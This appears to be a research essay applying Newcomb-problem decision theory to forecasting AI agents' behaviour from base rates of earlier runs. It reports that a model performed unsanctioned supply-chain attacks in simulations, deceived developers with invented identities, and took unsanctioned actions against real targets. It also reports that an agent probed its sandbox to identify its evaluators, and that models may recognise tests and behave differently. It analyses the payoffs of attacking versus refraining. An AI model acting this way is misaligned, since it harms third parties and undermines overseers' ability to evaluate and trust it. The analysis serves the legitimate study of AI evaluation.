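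A predictor that forecasts the more common choice gives a different result. Suppose 45% of a class take one box and 40% take both, for reasons unrelated to the agent's procedure, and the other 15% use that procedure. If the 15% take one box, 60% of the class are one-boxers and the opaque boxes are full. If the 15% take both, only 45% of the class are one-boxers and the opaque boxes are empty. FDT therefore recommends taking one box. But if 70% of the class took both boxes for unrelated reasons, the procedure's output couldn't change the forecast, and the agent should take both.

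| How the predictor makes its forecast | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people who use unrelated procedures | Both boxes | One box if *J* is above the threshold | Both boxes |
| From a class that includes people with the agent's exact procedure | Both boxes | One box if *J* is above the threshold | One box if they affect the forecast enough |
| From a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from itself | One box, if the copy cares about the original | One box | One box |

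FDT also rejects Neal's argument, but at a different step. An agent that follows FDT would smoke even when the lesion affects people's decision rules, because its decision can't affect whether it has the lesion. In the impersonal Newcomb problem, the forecast comes from other people's choices, and if enough of them use the agent's procedure, FDT recommends taking one box. So someone can agree with Neal about both smoking cases and still disagree with him about how many boxes to take.

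Knowing the forecast also matters less under FDT than under EDT. If an agent knows its class and the predictor's rule, EDT recommends taking both boxes, but FDT might still recommend taking one, because the rule may depend on what agents with the same decision procedure do. Neal notes that Yudkowsky and Soares would take only one box even if both were transparent. Most people find that hard to accept, since the agent can see the $1,000 it is leaving behind.

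### When procedures are only partly alike

People in the same class rarely reason in exactly the same way, and FDT has no settled account of what to do when their reasoning is only similar. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about. They discuss the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as completely under its "logical control", meaning that its decision settles theirs. On this view, its control over approximate models or similar agents should fall sharply as the similarity decreases. They ask, "But how does this work?", and offer no formula.

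The lack of a formula matters because a little control could be enough to justify taking one box. If a predictor copied one similar person's choice and the prizes were the usual ones, FDT would recommend taking one box whenever the agent's control over that choice was above 0.001. The recommendation would stay the same if control fell from 1 to 0.01, but not if it fell to 0.0001.

It isn't even clear what to measure. Imagine one agent that takes one box when a predictor's accuracy is above 60% and another that does so when it is above 75%. At 90%, both agents take one box. The first agent then considers what would happen if its procedure recommended taking both boxes. If it imagines that its cut-off was 95%, the other agent's choice stays the same. If it imagines that the argument for one-boxing was wrong, both agents' choices might change. The two rules don't determine which of these it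 should imagine.

Counting how often two agents agree won't establish whether they share a decision procedure. They might agree on 99% of their choices because most choices are easy, yet reason about predictors in completely different ways. Using agreement as the measure would also make FDT much more like EDT, because height can predict agreement without being evidence of a shared procedure.

Even exact copies raise a problem. If an agent can work out what its procedure will do, imagining a different output means imagining that a fixed calculation has a result it doesn't have. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it can prove that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is logically correct, because the program never takes the $10 and a false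 statement implies anything. Making the program slightly uncertain about its choice often fails to fix this.

Copies can also make different choices if their shared procedure includes a random step. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations of a participant and forecasts whatever most of them do. If the participant and the simulations each take one box with the same probability, the participant's average winnings are highest when that probability is about 99.98%. The gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, but Neal uses this result to reject the idea that a person and their simulations must choose alike.

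## How alike the choices of AI models and their copies are

Researchers can measure how often similar AI models make the same choice, even without a theory of partly similar procedures. They can run one model repeatedly on the same input, compare models from the same company, or ask models from many companies the same question. Runs of one model tend to agree most. Models from different companies also agree surprisingly often, though much of that agreement comes from the questions themselves.

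### Agreement that comes from the question

Suppose many models take a test where every question has two options, A and B. Each model picks A with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half. The models choose independently, yet any two of them give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An observer who saw the answers without the questions would find that a model picks A with probability 0.82 when another model picks A and 0.18 when the other picks B, which gives a *J* of 0.64. But on any single question *J* is zero, because one model's choice doesn't change the probability that another picks A.

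Neal's two classes of people produced a correlation in the same way. To learn what one model's choice reveals about another's, researchers have to subtract the agreement that the question alone predicts. (An agent that doesn't know which answer is popular can still treat its own choice as evidence about that, as in the impersonal Newcomb problem.)

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, made a correction of this kind. They asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and kept each model's top fifth. For comparison, they had 2,523 sets of sentences that people had highlighted in the same documents for their own purposes. Both people and models favour sentences of certain lengths in certain places, so two selections overlap even if nobody cares about the same content. Nakayashiki and Watanabe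 estimated this overlap by replacing the chosen sentences with random ones of similar length and position. They then calculated

excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences expected to be shared) / sentences each party chose

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 62.3% of the sentences they picked. Sentence position and length accounted for 42.0 percentage points of that overlap, leaving 20.3. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each model picked 14, and the two had 8.7 in common, 2.8 more than expected from position and length. Two human readers had 4.1 in common, 0.6 more than expected.

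| Pair | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.289 |
| Two runs of GPT-5.4 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.259 |
| Two runs of GPT-5.4, one with a reworded prompt | 0.248 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Two runs of GPT-4o | 0.101 |
| Median of 143 pairs from different companies | 0.089 |
| Two human readers | 0.040 |

The correction doesn't remove all of the documents' influence. A sentence that states an article's main finding might attract any careful reader, wherever it appears, and this would raise the excess for every pair. Part of the gap between models and people also comes from how their sets were chosen. The models' sets contained their top choices, while each reader's set was a random selection from everything that person had marked. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe treated the models the same way as the readers, the gap separating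 GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 from the readers shrank by half.

### Repeated runs of one model

A language model usually picks each word at random, according to a set of probabilities, so two runs on the same input can differ. The runs are independent, so seeing one helps predict another only if the observer doesn't already know how often the model makes each choice.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Each model made each decision ten times. At a stated similarity of 80%, six models always cooperated, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of its ten runs, and GPT-5.4 mini never did. The ninth, GPT-4o, chose more or less at random at every similarity level.

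The eight models other than GPT-4o cooperated at an average rate of about 84%. Suppose an observer knows the eight rates and sees one run, but doesn't know which model produced it. If the model cooperated in that run, the probability that it will cooperate in another is 97%. If it defected, the probability is only 16%, so *J* is about 0.81. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, these eight models defected essentially every time. Two runs of the same model would then almost always agree, but so would runs of two different models, so the observer would learn almost nothing from seeing one.

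For longer answers, researchers have to decide what counts as the same choice. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) measured similarity using embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The study collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Identical texts score 1, and the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired responses from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

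That contrast is large partly because the random pairs mostly answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief. They identified these pairs by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the main idea of each response. The median similarity was 0.72 with one method and 0.70 with the other, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Two responses can therefore score 0.8 largely because both are short metaphors about time in the usual chatbot style.

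Some of the original effect remains. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of response pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute what the score means, but when they repeated the measurement on 15 newer models, they also got an average of 0.805 for pairs of responses from the same model.

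One-word answers avoid the problem of measuring similarity. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted only exact matches after tidying up spelling. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs. Across all 96 prompts, it averaged about 1.6 different answers per prompt over the eight runs. Gouda and mango were not the most common answers among models, so for these two prompts, seeing one run helps predict the next better than knowing the question alone.

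All these figures are for runs with identical or nearly identical input. Rewording the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's excess agreement with itself only from 0.272 to 0.248, but other changes have larger effects. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the most common idea for a metaphor made up 48% of classifiable responses to a plain request, but only about 34% when the prompt told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), a study of gambles, some models often changed their choice when the two options were swapped. A log of earlier runs is therefore less useful for predicting a new run with different instructions.

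### Models of one family

Models from one company often share training data and methods, and sometimes learned parameters. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters for multiple-choice questions. They used models' answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). They counted agreement only where both models were wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

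When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. After Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy, coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the average was 42%, a shared company added about seven points and a shared base architecture about eight. Individual pairs of related models can agree much more often. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which added vision to a related text-only model, gave the same answer to 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

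The two Gemini models in Nakayashiki and Watanabe's table agreed slightly more with each other than GPT-5.4 did with itself, though the difference is within sampling error. In Parikh's weaker results, models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than their general tendency to avoid common answers would predict. He saw this only when he pooled whole families, and eight runs per prompt were too few to establish it for any single pair of models.

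For risky choices, how a model was trained seems to matter more than which company trained it. Ge and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between two gambles. They varied the problem in many ways, such as describing the same gamble as a gain or a loss, ran each variation ten times, and correlated the models' choice rates across the variations. Among the leading models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all reason at length before answering, had correlations above 0.8 with each other. So did the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Correlations between the two groups were typically about 0.6 or lower, so GPT-5.1 chose more like DeepSeek-R1 than like GPT-4.1.

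These correlations partly reflect the questions themselves. The reasoning models mostly picked the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and their correlations with a rule that always does so were between 0.86 and 1, so they would largely agree with each other even if they had nothing else in common. The choices of 360 people, however, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the rule, and no leading model's correlation with the human choices was above 0.42. So the prediction one can make from the question alone depends on who is answering. The study also used just three basic pairs of gambles, selected to bring out departures from the rule, so the division into two groups may be less sharp on other questions.

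### Models from different developers

Most of Kim and colleagues' pairs came from different companies, so the 60% agreement on Helm mainly describes unrelated models. Each Helm question had three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, and random errors would match about 13% of the time, but the models' errors matched 42% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Under Kim and colleagues' regression, two Helm models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed.

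The random baseline is too low, however, because wrong answers are rarely equally plausible. If one wrong option attracted 75% of all errors and the other two 12.5% each, models that erred independently would agree 59% of the time, which is almost the Helm figure. The link with accuracy may have a similar explanation. Good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with an especially plausible wrong option, or perhaps a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues' data show that models tend to be wrong together, which is what matters when using one model to catch another's mistakes. It is less clear how much one model's error helps predict another's once the question is known.

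Models from different developers can also have an undisclosed connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, but tempting wrong options alone could not plausibly explain such high agreement.

Jiang and colleagues report average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for different models' responses to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues found responses with different ideas at about the lower end of that range. The upper end, for pairs such as DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, suggests some real convergence.

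In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 models' metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses they collected and in 90.2% of the 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. The weaver appeared in only 3.3% of that larger set, so there was one dominant answer and many rare ones. At 90.2%, two independent responses would both mention the river 81% of the time.

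People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so it is unclear how much the models differ from human writers here. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online as a baseline, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they didn't use them.

For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with published norms for which members people name. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named, and a single answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The most popular answer had an average share of 63%. That share would have been 12% if the models had named each answer in proportion to its frequency in ordinary text, so word frequency does not explain the concentration.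 In three open models whose intermediate versions are public, most of the shift towards the most popular answers happened during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example responses.

Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. A predictor given these shares can forecast an unfamiliar model's answer quite well, and seeing one other model's answer would hardly improve the forecast.

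Some models are much harder to predict this way. Nearly a third of the answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 matched no other model's. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that pairs of small models had a median excess agreement of 0.041, about the same as two readers. Excess agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Newer models in their sample also tended to be larger, so they couldn't separate the effects of age and size.

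Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) present more evidence against a uniform "hivemind" in *Reach Into The CHOIR*. They asked nine models for ranked lists of answers to the same 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. The lists overlapped about 6.5 times as much as chance would predict for the narrowest requests, but only 1.09 times as much for the broadest, which included requests for metaphors about time. A simple classifier could tell from the ideas in the lists which model had written them 88% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing, even though the models had written those lists under various assigned personas. Models may therefore give the same first answer but differ in the answers they would give next.

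### How models answer Newcomb problems

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. The current benchmark, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands decision theories. The other 130 are about its attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

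More capable models tend to favor EDT over CDT. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld and colleagues with finding this first, and they quote Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found the same correlation. The cause is unknown. More capable models may apply a shared inclination more consistently, or they may have learned more from websites where people defend one-boxing.

Emery Cooper looked at the attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Excluding some with confounding features, there were 17. EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of these, so most of the departures don't indicate a preference for FDT. One of the 13 was a disguised version of the smoking lesion. Both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend the equivalent of smoking in that case, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining.

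The confounded questions may make the model seem less favourable to EDT than it is. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes one about whether an AI assistant must warn the programmer after noticing that a training program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, although someone could easily say no without accepting CDT.

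Models seem nearly unanimous on Newcomb's problem. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, jacktlab asked the major models, with web search switched off, whether they would take one box or two, and all favoured one. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports the same result but notes that a proper test would need thousands of runs of each model. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, by contrast, 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

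If the models really are unanimous, this is an extreme case of a question producing agreement. The unanimity may also be limited to this famous puzzle, since the models' training data includes many discussions of it. Endorsing an option in conversation is also different from giving up a payoff.

Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is closer to a real choice because a similar player replaces the predictor, as in Lewis's argument. The models agreed less here. Six of the nine always defected at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, then less and less as similarity rose, until it stopped cooperating altogether.

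To describe the models that switch, Kundu and colleagues propose that a player considering a change of strategy expects the other player to make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise to keep its current strategy. This is ordinary game theory when *b* is 0, and the players act as exact copies when *b* is 1. In Lewis's version, a cooperator who switches to defection gains $1,000 but loses the million with probability *b*, so cooperation is stable when *b* is at least 0.001, the usual threshold for *J*. The models' choices changed with the payoffs roughly as this account predicts, and the match was closer when they reasoned for longer.

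But the models responded in almost the same way whether the similarity score came from answers to moral dilemmas, science questions or personality tests, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it high.

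## When base rates from earlier AI runs bear on the next agent's decision

A person faces Newcomb's problem only once, so Neal's predictor has to learn about them from other people. A company that wants to forecast an AI agent's choice can run the same model hundreds of times in nearly the same situation and count what happens. The result is still a base rate, but every run in the class has the same learned parameters. By repeating runs, the company can also tell whether a rate of 30% comes from a model that varies between runs or from a mixture of models that each always do the same thing. Imrey and Dawid could not tell this for offenders because each had only one outcome.

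The next agent's choice may be good evidence about such records or none at all, depending on what the agent knows about its own model, that model's record and the rule the company uses.

### Unrequested attacks in simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a record of this kind, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, on 28 September 2026. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people's systems rely on. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with two older OpenAI models for comparison. The prompts only asked the models to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and AISI wanted to know how often they would also attack targets outside the exercise.

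Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives the same figure for Astra. Astra's tactics included inventing identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

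Language models simulated the whole environment using a tool called Petri, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity. The 29.2% therefore describes what the model attempts without those classifiers, not what a customer would see. According to Help Net Security, Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI's stricter instructions limited the exercise to a list of local systems.

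The percentages are probably not very precise. For instance, 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol in 48 runs of each model would produce them. With samples of that size, the 95% intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. Chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, but the true rates could be quite far from the published ones.

### A forecast that uses the two rates

Suppose a company uses Astra and Sol equally often for this kind of work. If the published rates hold, 2,000 runs would turn out as follows:

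| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of Astra | 292 | 708 |
| 1,000 runs of Sol | 63 | 937 |
| All runs | 355 | 1,645 |

Most runs of each model involve no attack. A company that always forecasts no attack is correct for 82% of runs, but *J* is zero because its forecast never varies. If the company instead forecasts an attack for every run of Astra and no attack for every run of the other model, it is correct for only 61% of runs. However, it identifies 82% of the runs with an attack and wrongly flags 43% of those without one, so *J* is 0.39.

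For this to be a Newcomb problem, the agent needs something to gain. Suppose that before each run, the company gives the agent full network access unless it has flagged the run. Access is worth 10 points to the agent, and attacking adds one point with or without access. Refraining corresponds to taking one box and attacking to taking both. The threshold for *J* is 0.1. These invented payoffs leave out the harm to other people and the lack of permission, which are good reasons to refrain whatever the company has forecast.

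An agent that doesn't know which model it is has a 57% chance of access if it refrains and an 18% chance if it attacks. It can expect 5.7 points for refraining and 2.8 for attacking, so EDT recommends refraining. But an agent that knows the rule and knows it is Astra knows it has no access, so it gets nothing if it refrains and one point if it attacks. An agent that knows it is Sol gets 10 points if it refrains and 11 if it attacks. In both cases *J* is zero, and with these payoffs EDT and CDT both recommend attacking.

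### What an agent knows about its own model

Many agents will be somewhere between certainty and complete ignorance. Let *t* be the agent's probability of being Astra before it chooses, *a* and *s* the attack rates of Astra and Sol, and *p* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*s* its overall probability of attacking. Then

*J* = *t*(1 − *t*)(*a* − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

| Probability of being Astra | Chance of access if it refrains | Chance of access if it attacks | *J* |
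|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2% | 95.5% | 0.037 |
| 10% | 92.3% | 66.0% | 0.262 |
| 50% | 57.0% | 17.7% | 0.392 |
| 90% | 12.8% | 2.3% | 0.105 |
| 99% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.011 |

An agent that is 90% sure it is Sol should still refrain under EDT by a comfortable margin. Sol rarely attacks, so an attack would be a strong sign that the agent is Astra. For an agent that is 90% sure it is Astra, *J* is barely above the threshold, because neither choice would much change its belief about which one it is. At 99% certainty either way, EDT recommends attacking.

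A developer can state the model's name in the agent's instructions. Otherwise, the model may get its own name wrong, because much of the text it learned from was written before it existed and may include other models' output.

An agent's own behaviour may also reveal which model it is. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking in AISI's tests, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An agent that knows this and notices that it has just asked for permission can be fairly sure that it isn't Sol. Its choice to attack or not then gives it almost no further evidence about which model it is, just as Susan's choice to smoke in the smoking lesion problem gives her almost no further evidence about whether she has the lesion once she has noticed her craving.

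An agent can know which model it is without knowing how often that model attacks. AISI measured the rates on a model that OpenAI had already trained, so the tested version can't have learned them from its training text. A later run could find them only in its prompt or by searching. Suppose an agent knows that it is Astra, starts by treating all attack rates as equally likely, and is told that the company flags every model with a rate above 10%. Its chance of access is then 19% if it refrains and 1% if it attacks. *J* is 0.18, so the agent's choice is still evidence about its access even though it knows its model's name.

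An agent that hasn't seen any records might estimate its rate by imagining the situation and asking itself what it would do, but this is a rough simulation whose accuracy someone would have to check. A developer could do so by asking a model, in separate runs and for many different scenarios, how often it would attack, and comparing the answers with what it did. Neal doesn't trust people's answers to hypothetical questions, and there is no obvious reason to trust a model's more.

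If a model's answers did match its measured rates, its agents could learn the base rate from their own answers. Their choices would then be poor evidence about the forecast, even if the company kept its records secret.

### One run and the policy behind it

A model's learned parameters and its input together determine how likely it is to make each choice. These probabilities are its policy for that input, and each run draws one choice from them.

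An agent that knows its policy and the company's rule gains no information from the random draw that selects its action. If Astra attacks with probability 29.2% and the company bases its forecast on that number, the runs that attack have the same chance of access as the runs that refrain. Neal's participant who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 is in the same situation and can infer the forecast from that probability.

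Choosing the policy itself is different. Neal mentions a variation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which a predictor that expects someone to take one box with probability *p* fills the opaque box with that same probability. EDT then recommends setting *p* to 1, and CDT recommends setting it to 0. The company could use a similar rule and give each agent access with a probability equal to its model's measured rate of refraining. If a model attacks with probability π, its runs earn on average

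10(1 − π) + π = 10 − 9π

| Policy | Average for runs that refrain | Average for runs that attack | Average for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 10 | – | 10 |
| Attack in 6.3% of runs | 9.37 | 10.37 | 9.43 |
| Attack in 29.2% of runs | 7.08 | 8.08 | 7.37 |
| Always attack | – | 1 | 1 |

Among runs of the same model, those that attack earn one point more than those that don't. But models that attack less often earn more overall, because the company trusts them more. An agent that asks only what its own run will earn is comparing runs of the same model, while an agent that asks what its policy should be is comparing models.

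The distinction also affects how to score a forecast. Neal suggests that if an observer can see the probability a participant has chosen, a forecast could count as correct when it names the more likely option. By that standard, forecasting no attack is correct for every run of Astra, including the 29.2% that attack. That is a fair way to score a forecast about a policy, but it doesn't help someone who has to stop a particular run.

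Random draws are also easier to predict for software than for people. Neal considers it unrealistic that a predictor could foresee how a participant's coin will land. But a language model usually gets its random numbers from a program, and a company that saved the program's starting value could replay the draw if its hardware repeats the calculation exactly. The company would then be simulating the agent, and *J* could be close to 1 even though the attack rate was still 29.2%.

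In practice, the outcome of a run is rarely pure chance. When Astra asked for permission, it received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. If one run reasons that such a reply permits an attack, other runs with the same parameters and similar input probably tended to reason that way too. That run's conclusion is therefore evidence about what AISI measured, at least for an agent that hasn't seen the results, but any remaining randomness in which words the model sampled is not evidence.

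An AI agent has less basis than a person for claiming that it is atypical. A person who thinks of a clever argument for taking both boxes may have had an unusual education that the predictor knows nothing about. But a run of Astra has no private history beyond its input, and earlier runs with a similar input had about the same chance of thinking of the same argument.

### How the three theories treat a measured policy

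CDT's recommendation depends on when the choice is made. A run that starts after the company has finished its tests can't change the record, so CDT recommends attacking for the extra point. But if someone chooses the policy before the tests, as a developer can when training the model, the policy causes the record. CDT then recommends a policy of never attacking, which would earn 10 points per run instead of one. It therefore recommends creating a model that won't follow CDT's recommendation to attack after the tests.

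EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent has read. An agent that has no information about its policy can treat its choice as evidence about the test results and should refrain. An agent that has seen the results of 48 earlier runs learns little from one more choice (by the earlier 1/(*n* + 3) rule, *J* is only about 0.02). So if the company publishes its records, it weakens EDT's reason for later agents to refrain.

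Under FDT, the agent should refrain in both cases if the tests ran the same procedure that is now choosing, because refraining then results in a better test record. Reading the record doesn't change this recommendation, just as seeing into the boxes doesn't change what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend in Newcomb's problem.

The next agent may not be running the same procedure as the recorded agents, though, because a model's choice depends on its input as well as its parameters. If the agent's prompt describes the company's records and the forecasting rule, its input differs from the input in every recorded run whose prompt mentioned neither. The model might attack in 29% of runs without this information and in 5% with it. FDT would then need an account of how far the output for one input determines the output for another, which is part of the unsolved problem of partly similar procedures.

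The company can avoid some of this difficulty by recording runs in which the prompt already describes the forecast. Neal's predictor does the same when it recruits people who believe in its accuracy. The company would have to record new runs whenever it changed the rule, because the new description would change the agent's input.

### An agent that may itself be part of the test

Neal excludes AI systems from the standard problem. He also requires participants to care only about their own winnings, not about future rounds or what other participants receive. Runs of a model may not meet this condition, because a model could value good results for later runs as much as for the current one. A run may also be unable to tell whether the company is testing it or using it.

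Suppose the company makes *n* test runs and later *m* real ones, and gives each real run access with a probability equal to the share of test runs that refrained. An agent that can't tell which kind of run it is should think it is in a test with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). If it is, refraining raises the chance of access by 1/*n* for each of the *m* real runs, which is worth 10*m*/*n* points in total. The expected benefit of refraining is therefore

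*n*/(*n* + *m*) × 10*m*/*n* = 10*m*/(*n* + *m*)

An agent that refrains gives up the one point it would have gained by attacking, so refraining is better when the number of real runs, *m*, is greater than *n*/9, where *n* is the number of test runs. With 48 test runs, six real runs are enough. CDT then recommends refraining, because the agent's choice might cause the company to trust later runs. The argument resembles Neal's case for one-boxing against a predictor that simulates people's thoughts, but it requires only a realistic test. It also requires the agent to care about the other runs, since a selfish agent would attack in both kinds of run.

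Comparing whole policies gives the same answer. If every run refrains rather than attacks, the real runs gain 10*m* points from access and all the runs together lose *n* + *m* points. The gain exceeds the loss under exactly the same condition.

### Different settings, different rankings

So far, Astra has been more likely to attack than Sol, but it did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. In realistic browsing and office tasks, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. The software security company Socket reports some of the figures in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Across 54,218 simulated tasks, OpenAI counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond its authorised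 target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

Suppose a company learned from AISI's results to flag Astra, then applied that rule to OpenAI's test of authorised targets, with the same number of runs from each model. It would flag none of the runs that went beyond their target and 66% of those that didn't. *J* would be −0.66, much worse than having no forecast. If the company flagged Sol instead, *J* would be +0.66. An agent that knew the company was using the wrong rule, but didn't know which model it was itself, would have to treat staying within its target as a bad sign for its access.

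The two organisations counted different kinds of behaviour, so their results don't contradict each other. Even within OpenAI's simulated tasks, Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol overall but more for credential searches. "Runs of Astra" is evidently too broad a class for forecasting whether an agent will break rules. A narrower class, such as runs of Astra on a cybersecurity task with loosely worded limits, would be more useful but would leave the company with fewer records.

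A real incident allows a rough comparison with the simulations. AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in eight or nine of its 43 runs (about 20%). Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two, in one or two of its 35 runs (3% to 6%).

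Sol's rate is close to the 6.3% from the later simulations. This may well be a coincidence, because there were so few cases and one count was broader, including any unsanctioned action rather than only completed supply-chain attacks. The difference between the two models is more informative, because a company that forecast trouble for Mythos 5 but not for Sol would have done better than chance on this challenge.

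### When a model recognises a test

A company that uses tests to forecast how a model will behave in real use assumes that the model acts the same way in both. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its environment was simulated. In some runs, Astra noted in its reasoning that the reply to its request for permission was probably automated.

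Sandboxes can reveal a lot about whoever runs them. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw identified AISI by name from inside a sandbox on the institute's research platform. It also inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

Recognising a simulation could bias an agent's base rate in either direction. Suppose Astra recognised the simulation in half of its runs. If it never attacked in those runs because it knew someone was watching, it must have attacked in 58.4% of the others to reach 29.2% overall. But perhaps it attacked more freely when it thought nobody could get hurt. If it attacked in half of the runs where it recognised the simulation, it attacked in only 8.4% of the rest. Both patterns give the same average, so a company can't tell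 from the average how often Astra would attack when it believes its surroundings are real.

Separating the runs by whether the model recognised the test would help if someone could do it reliably. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it is being graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to show. OpenAI currently measures metagaming from the model's written reasoning, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without writing this down.

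A model that always refrained in tests would also remove the correlation that EDT relies on. The company would find an attack rate of zero and forecast no attack for every real run, including those that went on to attack. *J* would be zero for real runs, whatever their true attack rate. If the agent knew that its model behaved this way, it would know before choosing that it had access.

FDT doesn't automatically recommend refraining either. If the procedure checks whether the run is a test, its output can differ between real runs and tests without changing the record. An agent that is sure it can tell the two apart therefore has no reason of this kind to refrain in a real run. The argument from uncertainty about being in a test also fails for such an agent, because it isn't uncertain. A company that relies on either argument needs tests that agents can't distinguish from real use, and AISI's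 findings suggest that this is difficult.

The August incident shows that models sometimes attack real targets during evaluations, but the agents may not have believed the targets were real. A model that thinks it is in an exercise may mistake the live internet for part of it.

### New models without a record

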